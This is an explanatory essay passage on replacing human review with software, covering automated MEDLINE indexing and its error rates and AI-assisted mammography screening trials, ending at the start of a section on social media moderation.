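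Headings spare searchers from guessing an author's words. In Wilson's example, an article that uses only the term "heart attacks" gets the heading "Myocardial infarction", and a search for that heading finds it. The vocabulary is a hierarchy, so a search for "central nervous system" also returns articles with the narrower headings "brain" and "spinal cord" (Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues, 2026, *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs*).

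Writers of systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a medical question and combine the results, depend most on this indexing. A broad search can return thousands of records, so reviewers use filters to cut the number. A common filter from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces such reviews, drops every record that has an animal heading but lacks the heading "Humans". If a trial of a milk diet in children gets the heading "Cattle" but not "Humans", the filter removes it before the reviewers can see it.

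An unindexed article has no animal heading, so the filter leaves it in the results. For this kind of search, wrong headings therefore do more harm than no headings, which complicates any comparison between fast automatic indexing and slower human indexing.

### From suggestions to full automation

NLM has researched automatic indexing since the 1980s and set up a project for it, the Indexing Initiative, in 1996. The project's main product, the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), started suggesting headings to indexers in 2002. Using the suggestions was optional. Mork and colleagues report that indexers consulted them for about 16% of articles in 2002 and 62% in 2014. NLM paid its contract indexers by the article, so they had good reason to use anything that saved time. Some of the most experienced indexers rarely looked at the suggestions because they worked faster without them.

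Before going further, NLM reviewed whether the headings were still worth assigning and concluded that they were. In 2018 it published a five-year plan that called for a range of indexing methods to add them to records on time (NLM Technical Bulletin, *MEDLINE 2022*, 2018). The later steps in the table come from NLM Technical Bulletin's *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021) and from *Filtering failure* by Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025).

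| From | Journals | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | All | Suggested headings | Read the article and chose the headings |
| 2011 | 14 at first | Assigned the headings | Corrected and completed every record |
| 2019 | 8 at first, 40% in 2021 | Assigned the headings | Scanned every record, and later only selected ones |
| April 2022 | All | Assigned the headings | Reviewed selected records and a random sample |
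| April 2024 | All | Assigned the headings with a new model, MTIX | Reviewed about a third of records |

At NLM, people first did the indexing themselves, then approved each of the software's outputs, then checked only some of them. The last change (third row) removed the human in the loop, as curators, the former indexers who now review the software's work, stopped scanning every record. The 2021 announcement mentions this change in half a sentence and explains that it allowed curation to keep up with the volume.

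In the National Library of Medicine's *NLM Office Hours* (2022), a public question session, staff explained why they had automated all indexing. About 5,300 journals were publishing more than a million articles a year. By early 2021 the backlog had reached some 600,000 articles, and in January of that year the average article waited more than 100 days. Sticco (2024) reported in *MEDLINE Indexing Update* that automation had processed a backlog of about 850,000 articles and cut the usual delay from one to three months to one day. The larger backlog figure may include articles that arrived while NLM was making the change.

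NLM cited volume and delay as reasons for the change but gave no cost per article, so its announcements don't contain enough information to apply the break-even rule. Cost clearly mattered, though. Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, reviewed 64 publications on the subject and identified shorter indexing times and lower administrative costs as the two main benefits.

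### Written rules and a trained model

MTIA, an automatic version of MTI, took over the indexing of all journals in 2022. It searched each article's title and abstract for headings, synonyms and trigger phrases from a dictionary, and took account of where and how often each one appeared. It could also take headings common among similar articles in PubMed. Finally, it applied ranking and filtering rules that NLM staff had written and adjusted over many years.

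MTIA often made mistakes by taking words too literally. For example, the software added a heading for every country that an abstract mentioned, even when there were 20 or 30, until the staff changed the rules. But an advantage of rules is that someone can find the faulty one. If a curator noticed that an acronym had caused the software to add the name of an unrelated drug, the developer could correct the cause and look for other records with the same mistake.

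MTIX, which replaced MTIA in April 2024, is a neural network. According to NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024), NLM trained it on millions of MEDLINE records published between 2007 and 2022. Engineers gave it each article's title, abstract, journal name, publication year, indexing year and headings, and it learned which headings tend to go with which articles. It can recognise "Hip Fractures" in the phrase "hip and knee fractures", and does not assign "Elephants" to an article that uses the phrase "the elephant in the room". For a new article, it scores the possible headings. The National Library of Medicine's *Supplemental Q&A from February 28, 2024 NLM Office Hours* (2024) explains that headings scoring above a threshold become the article's major topics, with some exceptions.

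Neither program uses the full text. NLM lacks the licences to process many articles by computer, and Sticco adds that the model can take in only a limited amount of text. This matters most for check tags, because authors often give the age and sex of their subjects only in the body of the article, sometimes only in a table. MTIX partly makes up for this because the people who indexed its training examples had read the whole article, so it can often predict from the abstract which headings the full text would justify. But if most trials of a drug include women, MTIX may tag the next trial "Female" even if it had only male patients.

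NLM compared the two programs using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Measured against human indexing, the overall score rose from 58% with MTIA to 74% with MTIX, and the score for check tags rose from 62% to 87%. The test used about 40,000 records from 2017 to 2022. Those years fall within the period of the training data, so the test did not measure how well MTIX handles topics that came up later.

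People still review about a third of the records. NLM chooses them largely by subject and type, favoring those that matter most to its users, such as clinical trials, systematic reviews and articles about genes or proteins. It therefore selects records where an error would cause a high loss (L in the break-even rule), rather than those with a high chance of error (p), as a confidence threshold would. As a result, a record with low-confidence indexing may get no review if few users are interested in its subject.

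### Two ways to measure accuracy

NLM also drew a random 10% of each day's records for curators to check. Between March and August 2022, this sample and a set of fully curated journals provided about 20,000 records. MTIA's precision on these records was about 94% and its recall was 86%. In another test, staff ran MTIA on about 500,000 articles that people had indexed. Its precision on those articles was about 80% and its recall was between 52% and 60%, although the speaker quoted these figures from memory.

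Most of the gap probably comes from what counted as a mistake. The curators judged each record by its title and abstract, so they did not count a heading as missing if only the full text justified it. They also started from MTIA's answer, as the postal researchers sometimes did, so automation bias may have raised both figures. The lower recall figure is more relevant to anyone searching for studies of a certain age group.

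Human indexing is also an imperfect standard. Mork and colleagues cite a 1983 comparison in which two indexers of the same article agreed on only about 48% of the main headings and 75% of the check tags. Sticco described a review in which indexers examined MTIX's apparent errors on 185 articles. Many were improvements on the original indexing or equally good alternatives, but NLM cannot separate these from real errors on a large scale.

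The National Library of Medicine also reported that users had sent only 147 queries about possible errors since the start of 2021, a period in which it had indexed more than two million articles. This is weak evidence of quality, because a searcher may notice an irrelevant article in the results but has no reason to report a relevant one that never appeared.

### What the animal filter dropped

Askin and colleagues, three librarians at the University of Manitoba, tested the effect on Cochrane's filter. In March 2023 they ran Cochrane's search for randomised trials (studies that assign people to treatments by chance) on MEDLINE records published in 2021 and 2022. They selected only the results that the animal filter would drop. NLM labels each record with its indexing method, so the librarians could divide these results into three groups by method. Two reviewers independently screened every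 record for human studies that the filter should have kept.

They repeated the exercise on records from May to December 2024, all of which MTIX had indexed without human review. The last row of the table shows the results, from *Still a filtering failure?* (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, 2026).

| Who indexed the records | Records dropped | Human studies among them | Clinical randomised trials among them |
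|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2021–2022 | 2,517 | 56 (2.2%) | 5 (0.20%) |
| MTIA with human review, 2021–2022 | 3,062 | 69 (2.3%) | 7 (0.23%) |
| MTIA alone, 2021–2022 | 4,865 | 205 (4.2%) | 67 (1.38%) |
| MTIX alone, 2024 | 2,285 | 25 (1.1%) | no figure |

The filter wrongly dropped some human studies. They made up nearly twice as large a share of the dropped records with MTIA alone as with human indexing, and for clinical randomised trials the share was nearly seven times as large. These figures don't show what fraction of all human studies the filter dropped. The sevenfold figure also depends on only five trials in the human-indexed group, so by a rough calculation the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 17.

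The groups also differed in other ways, because NLM moved its journals to automatic indexing in stages, so people and MTIA were not indexing the same journals. For instance, all 522 articles in languages other than English were in the automatic group. But the kinds of mistake suggest that MTIA caused much of the gap. In 32 of its 205 errors, the abstract mentioned earlier research on animals, which seems to have been enough to trigger an animal heading. None of the human indexers' errors had this cause. Another 39 of MTIA's errors involved an animal product such as meat or milk, and 17 of those were studies of diets. MTIA even gave animal headings to some articles that, according to their abstracts, had excluded animals.

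Records that a curator reviewed did about as well as those that people indexed from scratch, even though curators work from the title and abstract. This suggests that the review caught most of MTIA's extra errors on this point. NLM chose which records to review, so the comparison isn't a fair test, but it is some evidence that the human check was still worth having when NLM dropped it for most records.

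MTIX's error rate of 1.1% was half the earlier human rate, a difference too large to be explained by chance alone. However, the second study compared MTIX on articles from 2024 with people on articles from 2021 and 2022, so some of the improvement may come from a different mix of articles. The most common cause of the remaining errors was papers that reported both an animal study and a human one, which human indexers had often got wrong too.

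NLM made indexing fully automatic in April 2022, when its program still made about twice as many of these mistakes as people did. The better program came two years later, and it may be good enough at this task that a person reviewing every record would add little.

### Missed concepts and figures of speech

The filter depends on only a few of some 30,000 headings. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (2025), by Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, looked at how well MTIA's headings covered the main concepts of articles from February and March 2023. According to a summary by Smalheiser and colleagues, 47% of the records had a fault that could affect whether a search finds them. Some had a wrong heading, some had a general heading where a more precise one existed, and others had no heading for an important concept.

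MTIA's errors affected some subjects more than others. Askin and colleagues cite work by Philippopoulos, who found that MTIA had never assigned the heading for intersex people, although about 100 records should have had it. They also report that the use of common check tags such as "Adult" and "Female" fell sharply while MTIA was in use. Reviewers often use these tags to limit a search by age or sex, so the errors probably affect more than searches that use the animal filter, but nobody seems to have measured this.

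Wilson studied the opposite mistake, a heading that should not be there. In June 2024 there were 1,705 automatically indexed records with the heading "Malus", the genus of apple trees. Wilson checked them all and found that 135 (7.9%) had nothing to do with apples. Of these, 80 used a figure of speech, such as comparing apples to apples, and 23 were about the company Apple.

These errors came from MTI and MTIA, although Giustini and colleagues attribute them to MTIX. Wilson found that MTIX had indexed 82 of the 1,705 records, all correctly. By the rule of thumb in the previous section (three divided by the number of clean audits), an error rate above about 3.7% is unlikely. The sample is small and covers only one heading, and Wilson did not check for articles about apples that MTIX had missed.

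An extra apple article mostly wastes a reviewer's time, but a wrong heading does more damage when it replaces the right one. Wilson found an editorial in the journal *Nature Cancer*, "Tackling Metastasis", about the spread of tumours. In May 2025 its headings included "Football" and "Athletic Performance", and none related to cancer.

People make these mistakes too. In an earlier analysis, Smalheiser and colleagues estimated that NLM's human indexers missed about 3% of randomised trials and wrongly labelled about 5% of the articles they marked as trials. They also cite much higher error rates for narrower headings. For example, 41% of the case reports with the heading "Papilledema" (swelling of the optic nerve) should not have had it. The evidence against MTIA is strongest where someone compared it with people on the same task, as in the first filter study, because we cannot tell from an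 error rate for one heading alone whether people would have done better.

### Errors that stay in the record

A wrong heading in MEDLINE stays in the record and affects every later search that uses it, whereas a wrong barcode from the Postal Service's reader delayed one letter. NLM indexed 85,000 articles in August 2022. At that rate, MTIA would have processed about two million in the two years before NLM replaced it with MTIX, which applies only to new records.

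NLM corrects some of its older automated indexing. In *Filtering failure*, Askin and colleagues found that NLM had changed 14 of their records from automated to curated after their search, often to add a human heading. Garlock, in *Characterizing curation*, built a public log of such changes. It lists 1,084 records that moved from automated to curated indexing, 23% of which had their headings changed, and 110 that people indexed again, all with changes. But curators concentrate on the most important types of article and generally do not add missing headings outside a narrow set, according to a message to a librarians' mailing list that Askin and colleagues quote. In 2026, Askin and colleagues reported that some human studies from the MTIA years still lacked the right headings.

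Running MTIX over the old records would be an obvious remedy, and NLM has considered doing so on a limited scale. Re-indexing would change the results of searches that reviewers have published for others to repeat, and MTIX would replace some correct headings with wrong ones. Neither problem seems a strong reason to leave a human trial filed as an animal study. NLM could reduce the first by publishing a log of its changes, as Garlock has begun to do.

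It is hard to say how much harm the errors have done, because nobody knows what the reviews relying on the index missed. Askin and colleagues counted hundreds of evidence reviews that used Cochrane's search strategy and were published while MTIA was in use. Many reviewers also search other databases and follow up references, so they may have found some of the dropped trials anyway. But searching other databases helps less than it might, because the commercial database Embase takes its headings for some journals from MEDLINE, including the errors.

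NLM pays to correct indexing errors, but searchers and ultimately patients bear the losses those errors cause. NLM can hardly take these losses into account when no one has measured them, even though a public library presumably cares more about its users than a firm that counts only its own losses. It did track the backlog and the delay.

### Where new training examples come from

Much of MTIX's accuracy comes from training examples that human indexers produced. The indexers read entire articles, which is why MTIX can predict headings that the abstract does not mention. They indexed articles to help people search, and the training data were a by-product. NLM therefore stopped getting new examples when it ended routine human indexing in April 2022.

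However, the vocabulary keeps changing. NLM added 311 headings in 2024, and no earlier article had them. MTIA could use a new heading as soon as staff entered the term and its synonyms in the dictionary, but MTIX cannot assign a heading that was not in its training data. Sticco described a temporary solution called "MTIA-lite", which covers new headings with the older literal matching that MTIX was meant to replace. Sticco also listed generating training data for new headings as one of NLM's next tasks.

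Old headings gradually go out of date. Jim Mork, one of MTI's developers, said in the 2022 session that he preferred training examples no more than five to ten years old, because the vocabulary and the indexing rules change every year. The data for MTIX go back further, to 2007. With a five-year limit, hardly any routine human indexing will be recent enough to meet his standard after April 2027. With a ten-year limit, that point will come in 2032.

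The records that curators review can only partly replace the training data NLM has lost. Curators start from the software's headings and see only the title and abstract, so a future model trained on these records would learn less about what the full text contains. If curators seldom add missing headings, the model would also learn to omit them. Training on MTIX's unreviewed output would cost even less, but the new model would reproduce MTIX's mistakes.

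NLM said in 2022 that it was preparing retraining sets from articles that people had indexed. It could keep these sets current by having people index a random sample of articles each year, working from the full text and without seeing MTIX's output. The same sample would give a fairer measure of accuracy than the curators' 94%, and it would provide the human-indexed comparison group that the second filter study lacked. It would not contain enough examples of rare topics. A new heading that fits one article in 10,000 would apply to about 100 of a year's million articles, and a 10% sample would include only about 10 of them. To train a model on that heading, someone who knows the subject would have to find the other 90. NLM still had people who could do this in 2022, when all its curators were former indexers, but the job that trained them no longer exists.

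## Reading mammograms in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening programmes have been much slower than NLM to drop human work. A screening error can delay a woman's treatment by years, whereas a missing heading in MEDLINE is hard to connect with harm to any one patient. Researchers have also tested the possible changes on hundreds of thousands of women.

### Two radiologists for each woman

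A screening programme invites all women in a certain age range, such as 50 to 69 in Germany, to have a mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breasts. In most organised programmes in Europe, two radiologists read each woman's images, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. In Germany, the two radiologists work independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and may call the woman back for more tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. Doctors call this a recall, which is unrelated to the recall of a classifier. They call the latter sensitivity, which here means the share of all cancers that screening finds.

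Nearly all women who attend screening are healthy. Among the 461,818 women whom Eisemann and colleagues followed, radiologists called back 42 in every 1,000 and found cancer in six of those 42. A reader therefore looks at about 160 women's images for each cancer, and people tend to miss rare things. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even with two readers. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening.

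The second reader doubles the human labour for a task in which the vast majority of results are negative, as Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. European guidelines recommend double reading, but several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain it easily, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Newer guidelines recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies, which will add images. The cost of a review (c in the break-even rule) therefore includes the loss of time the radiologist could have spent reading other patients' images.

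### How a risk score divides the images

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three uses of AI in screening. It can replace one of the two readers, sort images by risk, or show a radiologist what it has found before she decides. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) combined the last two. It used Transpara, a neural network sold by the company ScreenPoint Medical, in this way:

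1. The software analyses a woman's images and gives them a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Images with a score of 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and images with a score of 10 go to two.
3. The software marks suspicious areas to help the radiologists find cancers.
4. The radiologists decide whether to call the woman back.

The number of readings fell by about 44%. Removing the second reader from every image would have cut it by 50%, so nearly nine in ten women must have had a single reader.

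A person still approved every woman's result, but nobody checked the software's decision that one reader was enough, so the sorting step was autonomous. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested how well the top score, 10, picks out cancers. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 87.1% scored 10 with the version used in MASAI and 93.5% with a newer version. Of the interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or which were not yet visible, about 45% scored 10 with either version. Some cancers will therefore always go to a single reader with a reassuring score.

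### The Swedish trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading without AI, and later excluded 19. The table also uses Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), and the counts in Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

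| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Number of readings | about 44% lower | |

The main question was whether single reading would miss more cancers. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed by a small margin. Telegraph India credited AI with a 12% reduction, but the data are also compatible with no reduction.

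The increase in cancers found at screening is much more certain, but its meaning is less clear. The AI group had 76 more of these cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers, a net difference of 65 diagnoses, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same amount of disease. Some of the extra cancers are probably ones that ordinary reading would have found at the next screening, and finding them sooner is the purpose of the programme. Others may be overdiagnoses, meaning cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The 65 extra diagnoses also raise the AI group's sensitivity figure, which would be about 77% without them.

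*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers overdiagnosis an unlikely explanation for the additional cancers, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is somewhat reassuring, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused harm could fit the same description. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

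MASAI is still the strongest evidence in this field. For most women, it supports replacing two unaided radiologists with one who has the software's score and marks. It cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks, and it provides no direct evidence about removing the remaining radiologist.

### Routine use in Germany

Eisemann and colleagues observed 12 German screening sites as they started using a different product, Vara MG, in their daily work. Their study, PRAIM, ran from July 2021 to February 2023 and involved 119 radiologists. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

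Two radiologists still read every woman's images. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, the software showed a warning and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then change the reading or keep it.

The radiologists, not the researchers, decided whether to use the software for each examination. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists had used it. Some radiologists read the images tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. The AI group therefore had a disproportionate share of easy images. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to give the most weight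 to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted increase in detection is 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The finding that AI did not increase callbacks depends entirely on the adjustment. To test the method, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of only 0.8%, which is consistent with a sound method. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the test does not rule out a moderate bias. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never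 become dangerous.

PRAIM is most useful as evidence of how radiologists work with the software. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds on one without a tag, and 99 seconds on one in the safety net. The examinations tagged normal were probably easier to read, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so the tag may explain only part of the difference.

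### Programmes in 2026

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the British study GEMINI, which ran a third product, Mia, alongside normal double reading for 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Radiologists saw Mia's output only when it recommended calling a woman back and they had decided not to. They looked again at 1,345 such cases, called back 55 women and found 11 more cancers.

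That arrangement added a check rather than removing one, but the researchers also used the results to simulate others. In one, the software replaced the second radiologist whenever it and the first radiologist agreed that nothing was wrong. This would have cut readings by 37% without missing any cancer that double reading had found. A simulation cannot show, however, whether radiologists read differently when they know that the software is the only other reader.

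De Vries and colleagues report that the screening programme in the Danish capital region already uses AI routinely, with a third fewer readings and a fifth fewer callbacks. According to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026), a much larger British trial is testing AI as a replacement for the second reader on 700,000 women at 30 sites. These programmes are deciding whether they need two radiologists for each image, which is less radical than the proposal to have none.

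### The case for letting AI clear images alone

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, applied an open-source risk model called Mirai to 114,229 old mammograms from one American centre, where ordinary care does not include a second reader. They knew which women had developed cancer within a year and which women the radiologists had called back. The table divides their results by risk score.

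| Risk score | Images | Cancers that radiologists found | Readings per cancer found | Healthy women called back per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 30 | 1,371 | 81 |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 44,093 (39%) | 111 | 397 | 30 |
| Above 0.20 | 29,009 (25%) | 575 | 50 | 6 |

De Vries and colleagues put the average reading time at 59 seconds per mammogram. At that speed, for each cancer they found in the lowest-risk group, radiologists spent about 22 hours reading and called back 81 healthy women. In the highest-risk group, they spent less than an hour and called back six healthy women for each cancer found.

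This is the break-even rule with unusual values. The loss from a missed cancer (L) is very large, but in the lowest-risk group the chance of one (p) is tiny, and the harm from false alarms offsets part of the benefit of reading. A programme might well decide that finding one cancer is worth 22 hours of a radiologist's time, but if she has no hours to spare, it must also consider how else she could use them. Radiologists missed 66 cancers in the highest-risk group. If she spent the 22 hours on second readings there, the images she read would include about three of those cancers, and catching one of them would make up for the one missed in the lowest-risk group.

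Bernstein and colleagues similarly estimate that letting AI alone clear the lowest-ranked 36% of images would cause no net increase in missed cancers if radiologists then found 30% of the cancers they now miss in the remaining images. They stress that the 30% is hypothetical and that nobody knows the true figure.

Data from the German PRAIM study support the same conclusion. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the software had tagged normal, or one in about 5,800. To find them, they called back 3,067 women, or 68 for each cancer, compared with about seven for each cancer in the whole programme. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the images tagged normal, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than that of double reading without AI, with 15% fewer callbacks.

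The Spanish trial AITIC came closest to testing this in practice. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) describes how researchers in Córdoba compared ordinary double reading with an AI strategy on the images of 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, Transpara cleared the images it scored as low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. This cut readings by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it also raised callbacks from 4.8% to 5.5%. ScreenPoint, which sells the software, counts 11 cancers missed with AI and 54 without, a difference of 43. The detection rates imply a gain of only about 30 cancers, so the counts probably use a different definition.

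These totals can make clearance look better than it is, because letting software clear images cannot increase the number of cancers found and may reduce it. The gains in both PRAIM and AITIC came from the help that radiologists had with other images, and a programme could keep that help and still have radiologists read the low-risk ones. In the PRAIM calculation, clearance removed more than half of the readings but slightly lowered the gain in detection, from 17.6% to 16.7%.

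| Study | Radiologists per image in ordinary practice | Procedure with AI | Did any woman have no human reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Two | One for scores 1 to 9, two for 10 | No |
| PRAIM | Two | Two, with tags and warnings | No, clearance was a calculation |
| GEMINI | Two | Two, with an extra review of some cases | No, other procedures were simulations |
| AITIC | Two | None for low risk, two for the rest | No, ordinary double reading ran alongside |
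| Bernstein and colleagues | One | None below the threshold | No, the images were old |

A Norwegian simulation discussed by Yao and Chae has the same limitation. AI sorting would have reduced human readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Dropping one of two readers can remove at most half of the readings, so a 70% reduction means that at least 40% of the images would have had no human reader.

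### Objections to AI-only clearance

The most obvious objection to clearance is that it could miss cancers, and this is difficult to settle. The estimates for PRAIM and AITIC count only cancers that radiologists found. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed appear later, and counting them in PRAIM requires two to three years of follow-up. Clearance would not cause those misses, but it would end any chance of better readers catching them.

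Once the software clears images alone, the programme also stops learning what a radiologist would have found in them. An audit sample would help less than it does for wrong barcodes. If radiologists re-read a random 10% of PRAIM's tagged examinations, they would expect to find four or five cancers. If the software missed 50% more cancers, they would expect to find about seven, and chance could easily produce that difference. The programme would have to wait for interval cancers to detect the decline, and would clear many more women in the meantime.

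Such a decline is possible because the software's performance depends on the machines that take the images. Earlier work in Aberdeen had indicated that changes to mammography equipment can affect AI performance, so de Vries and colleagues paused such changes during GEMINI. Even so, the software recommended calling back 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because the mammography machines' software had been updated before the study began. The vendor had advised recalibration, but there was no time for it. Calling back more women creates extra work, but a shift toward calling back fewer would result in missed cancers.

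In the same study, an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software, and the software could not process another 1,260 examinations that fell outside its intended use. No woman went without a result, because radiologists read every examination anyway. If they stopped doing so, a programme would need a reliable way to notice these cases and enough staff to read them.

Kalyan Sivasailam, the founder of an Indian radiology company, told the Press Trust of India that MASAI's results came from a well-organised Swedish programme with standardised equipment, while image quality in India varies widely between hospitals. PRAIM offers some reassurance because its sites used machines from five manufacturers, but all the sites belonged to one national programme.

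Liability is also an obstacle. Sánchez observes that a diagnosis can be traced to a licensed clinician, whereas responsibility for an algorithm's output is spread among its developers, the organisation that deploys it and its users. A hospital would probably face a claim if software alone cleared a woman who turned out to have cancer, but it would get little credit for the healthy women it did not call back. This could lead hospitals to keep a radiologist reading images that are not worth her time, and to let her spend only a few seconds on each.

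### What regulators allow

ScreenPoint Medical states that its American clearance and European certificate cover Transpara only as an aid to physicians reading the images. Decisions about patients should not be based on its analysis alone, and neither approval covers using it to clear mammograms without a physician. A hospital that did so would be acting outside the product's intended use, which would probably increase the hospital's share of the liability. In Germany, a binding national guideline also governs the screening programme and its double reading.

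Regulators do not object to autonomous diagnosis in principle. Sánchez describes a trial of software that detects eye disease without a specialist checking its answer. Among 900 people with diabetes, it found 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets set for the US Food and Drug Administration. Such software may be easier to accept because many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination. In breast screening, a radiologist already reads the mammograms, so a regulator has to compare the software with the radiologist.

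The AITIC researchers want automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software before any programme adopts their strategy, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Eisemann and colleagues call for guidelines that define when AI-supported reading may replace human double reading, based on an assessment of the risks and the legal position.

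### When the software is wrong

For now, a radiologist still reads the mammograms, and her value as a safeguard depends on what she does when the software makes a mistake. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system but chosen by the researchers. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

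| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still rated over half of the images incorrectly. The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. Choosing the exact category is harder than deciding whether to call a woman back, so the results may exaggerate the harm to patients.

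Other experiments suggest that incorrect AI output also affects the decision about the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw incorrect estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the right category, they still changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study of the error that matters most in screening, a cancer that the software marks as normal. The median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. In the break-even rule, this lowers d, the chance that the reviewer catches an error, so a reading prevents only 55% as much loss as before.

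Very experienced readers may resist false alarms better. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the software falsely marked aneurysms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated only 23% of these scans as clear, down from 63% without AI, while very experienced readers' ratings did not change. The study had only nine readers, however, and a false alarm directs a reader to something she can inspect, which a false "normal" does not.

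These findings are consistent with MASAI, whose radiologists presumably had the same bias, so the trial's results include the effects of that bias. But the trial measured radiologists working with software that performed well. The experiments suggest that if new equipment made the software less accurate, the single reader would miss many of the additional errors, so a programme should not rely on her to notice the decline.

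The bias also affects the argument over AI-only clearance. A radiologist who spends 16 seconds on a tagged image and expects it to be normal may be reviewing it in little more than name, and removing her would then mean few additional missed cancers. PRAIM gives a hint of this. Radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 tagged examinations when at least one of them used the AI viewer, and 23 per 100,000 when neither did. The gap may have another cause, because the counts are small (20 and 25 cancers), the radiologists chose which viewer to use, and those with AI actually called back slightly more women from this group. If the tag is the cause, PRAIM's figure of one cancer in 5,800 tagged examinations understates how many cancers attentive readers would find, and therefore how many AI-only clearance would miss.

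In comments to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested remedies such as showing radiologists how probable each answer is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Teaching may not be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians even after they were trained in AI.

Another remedy is to withhold the software's answer until the radiologist has given hers. PRAIM did this with its safety net but not with its normal tag, while GEMINI withheld all of the software's output until both readers had finished. This keeps the human opinion independent, but it gives up most of the time that AI could save, because radiologists have to read every image as if there were no software. In Aberdeen, the live procedure increased the workload by 6%.

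## Moderating posts on social media

Moderation means finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules. Human moderators have never reviewed most posts on Facebook or YouTube, whereas a radiologist still reads nearly every image in breast screening. Posts go live as soon as users upload them, and moderators see only those that software or another user has flagged. Removing human supervision means letting software decide what happens to the flagged posts too.

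### From upload to appeal

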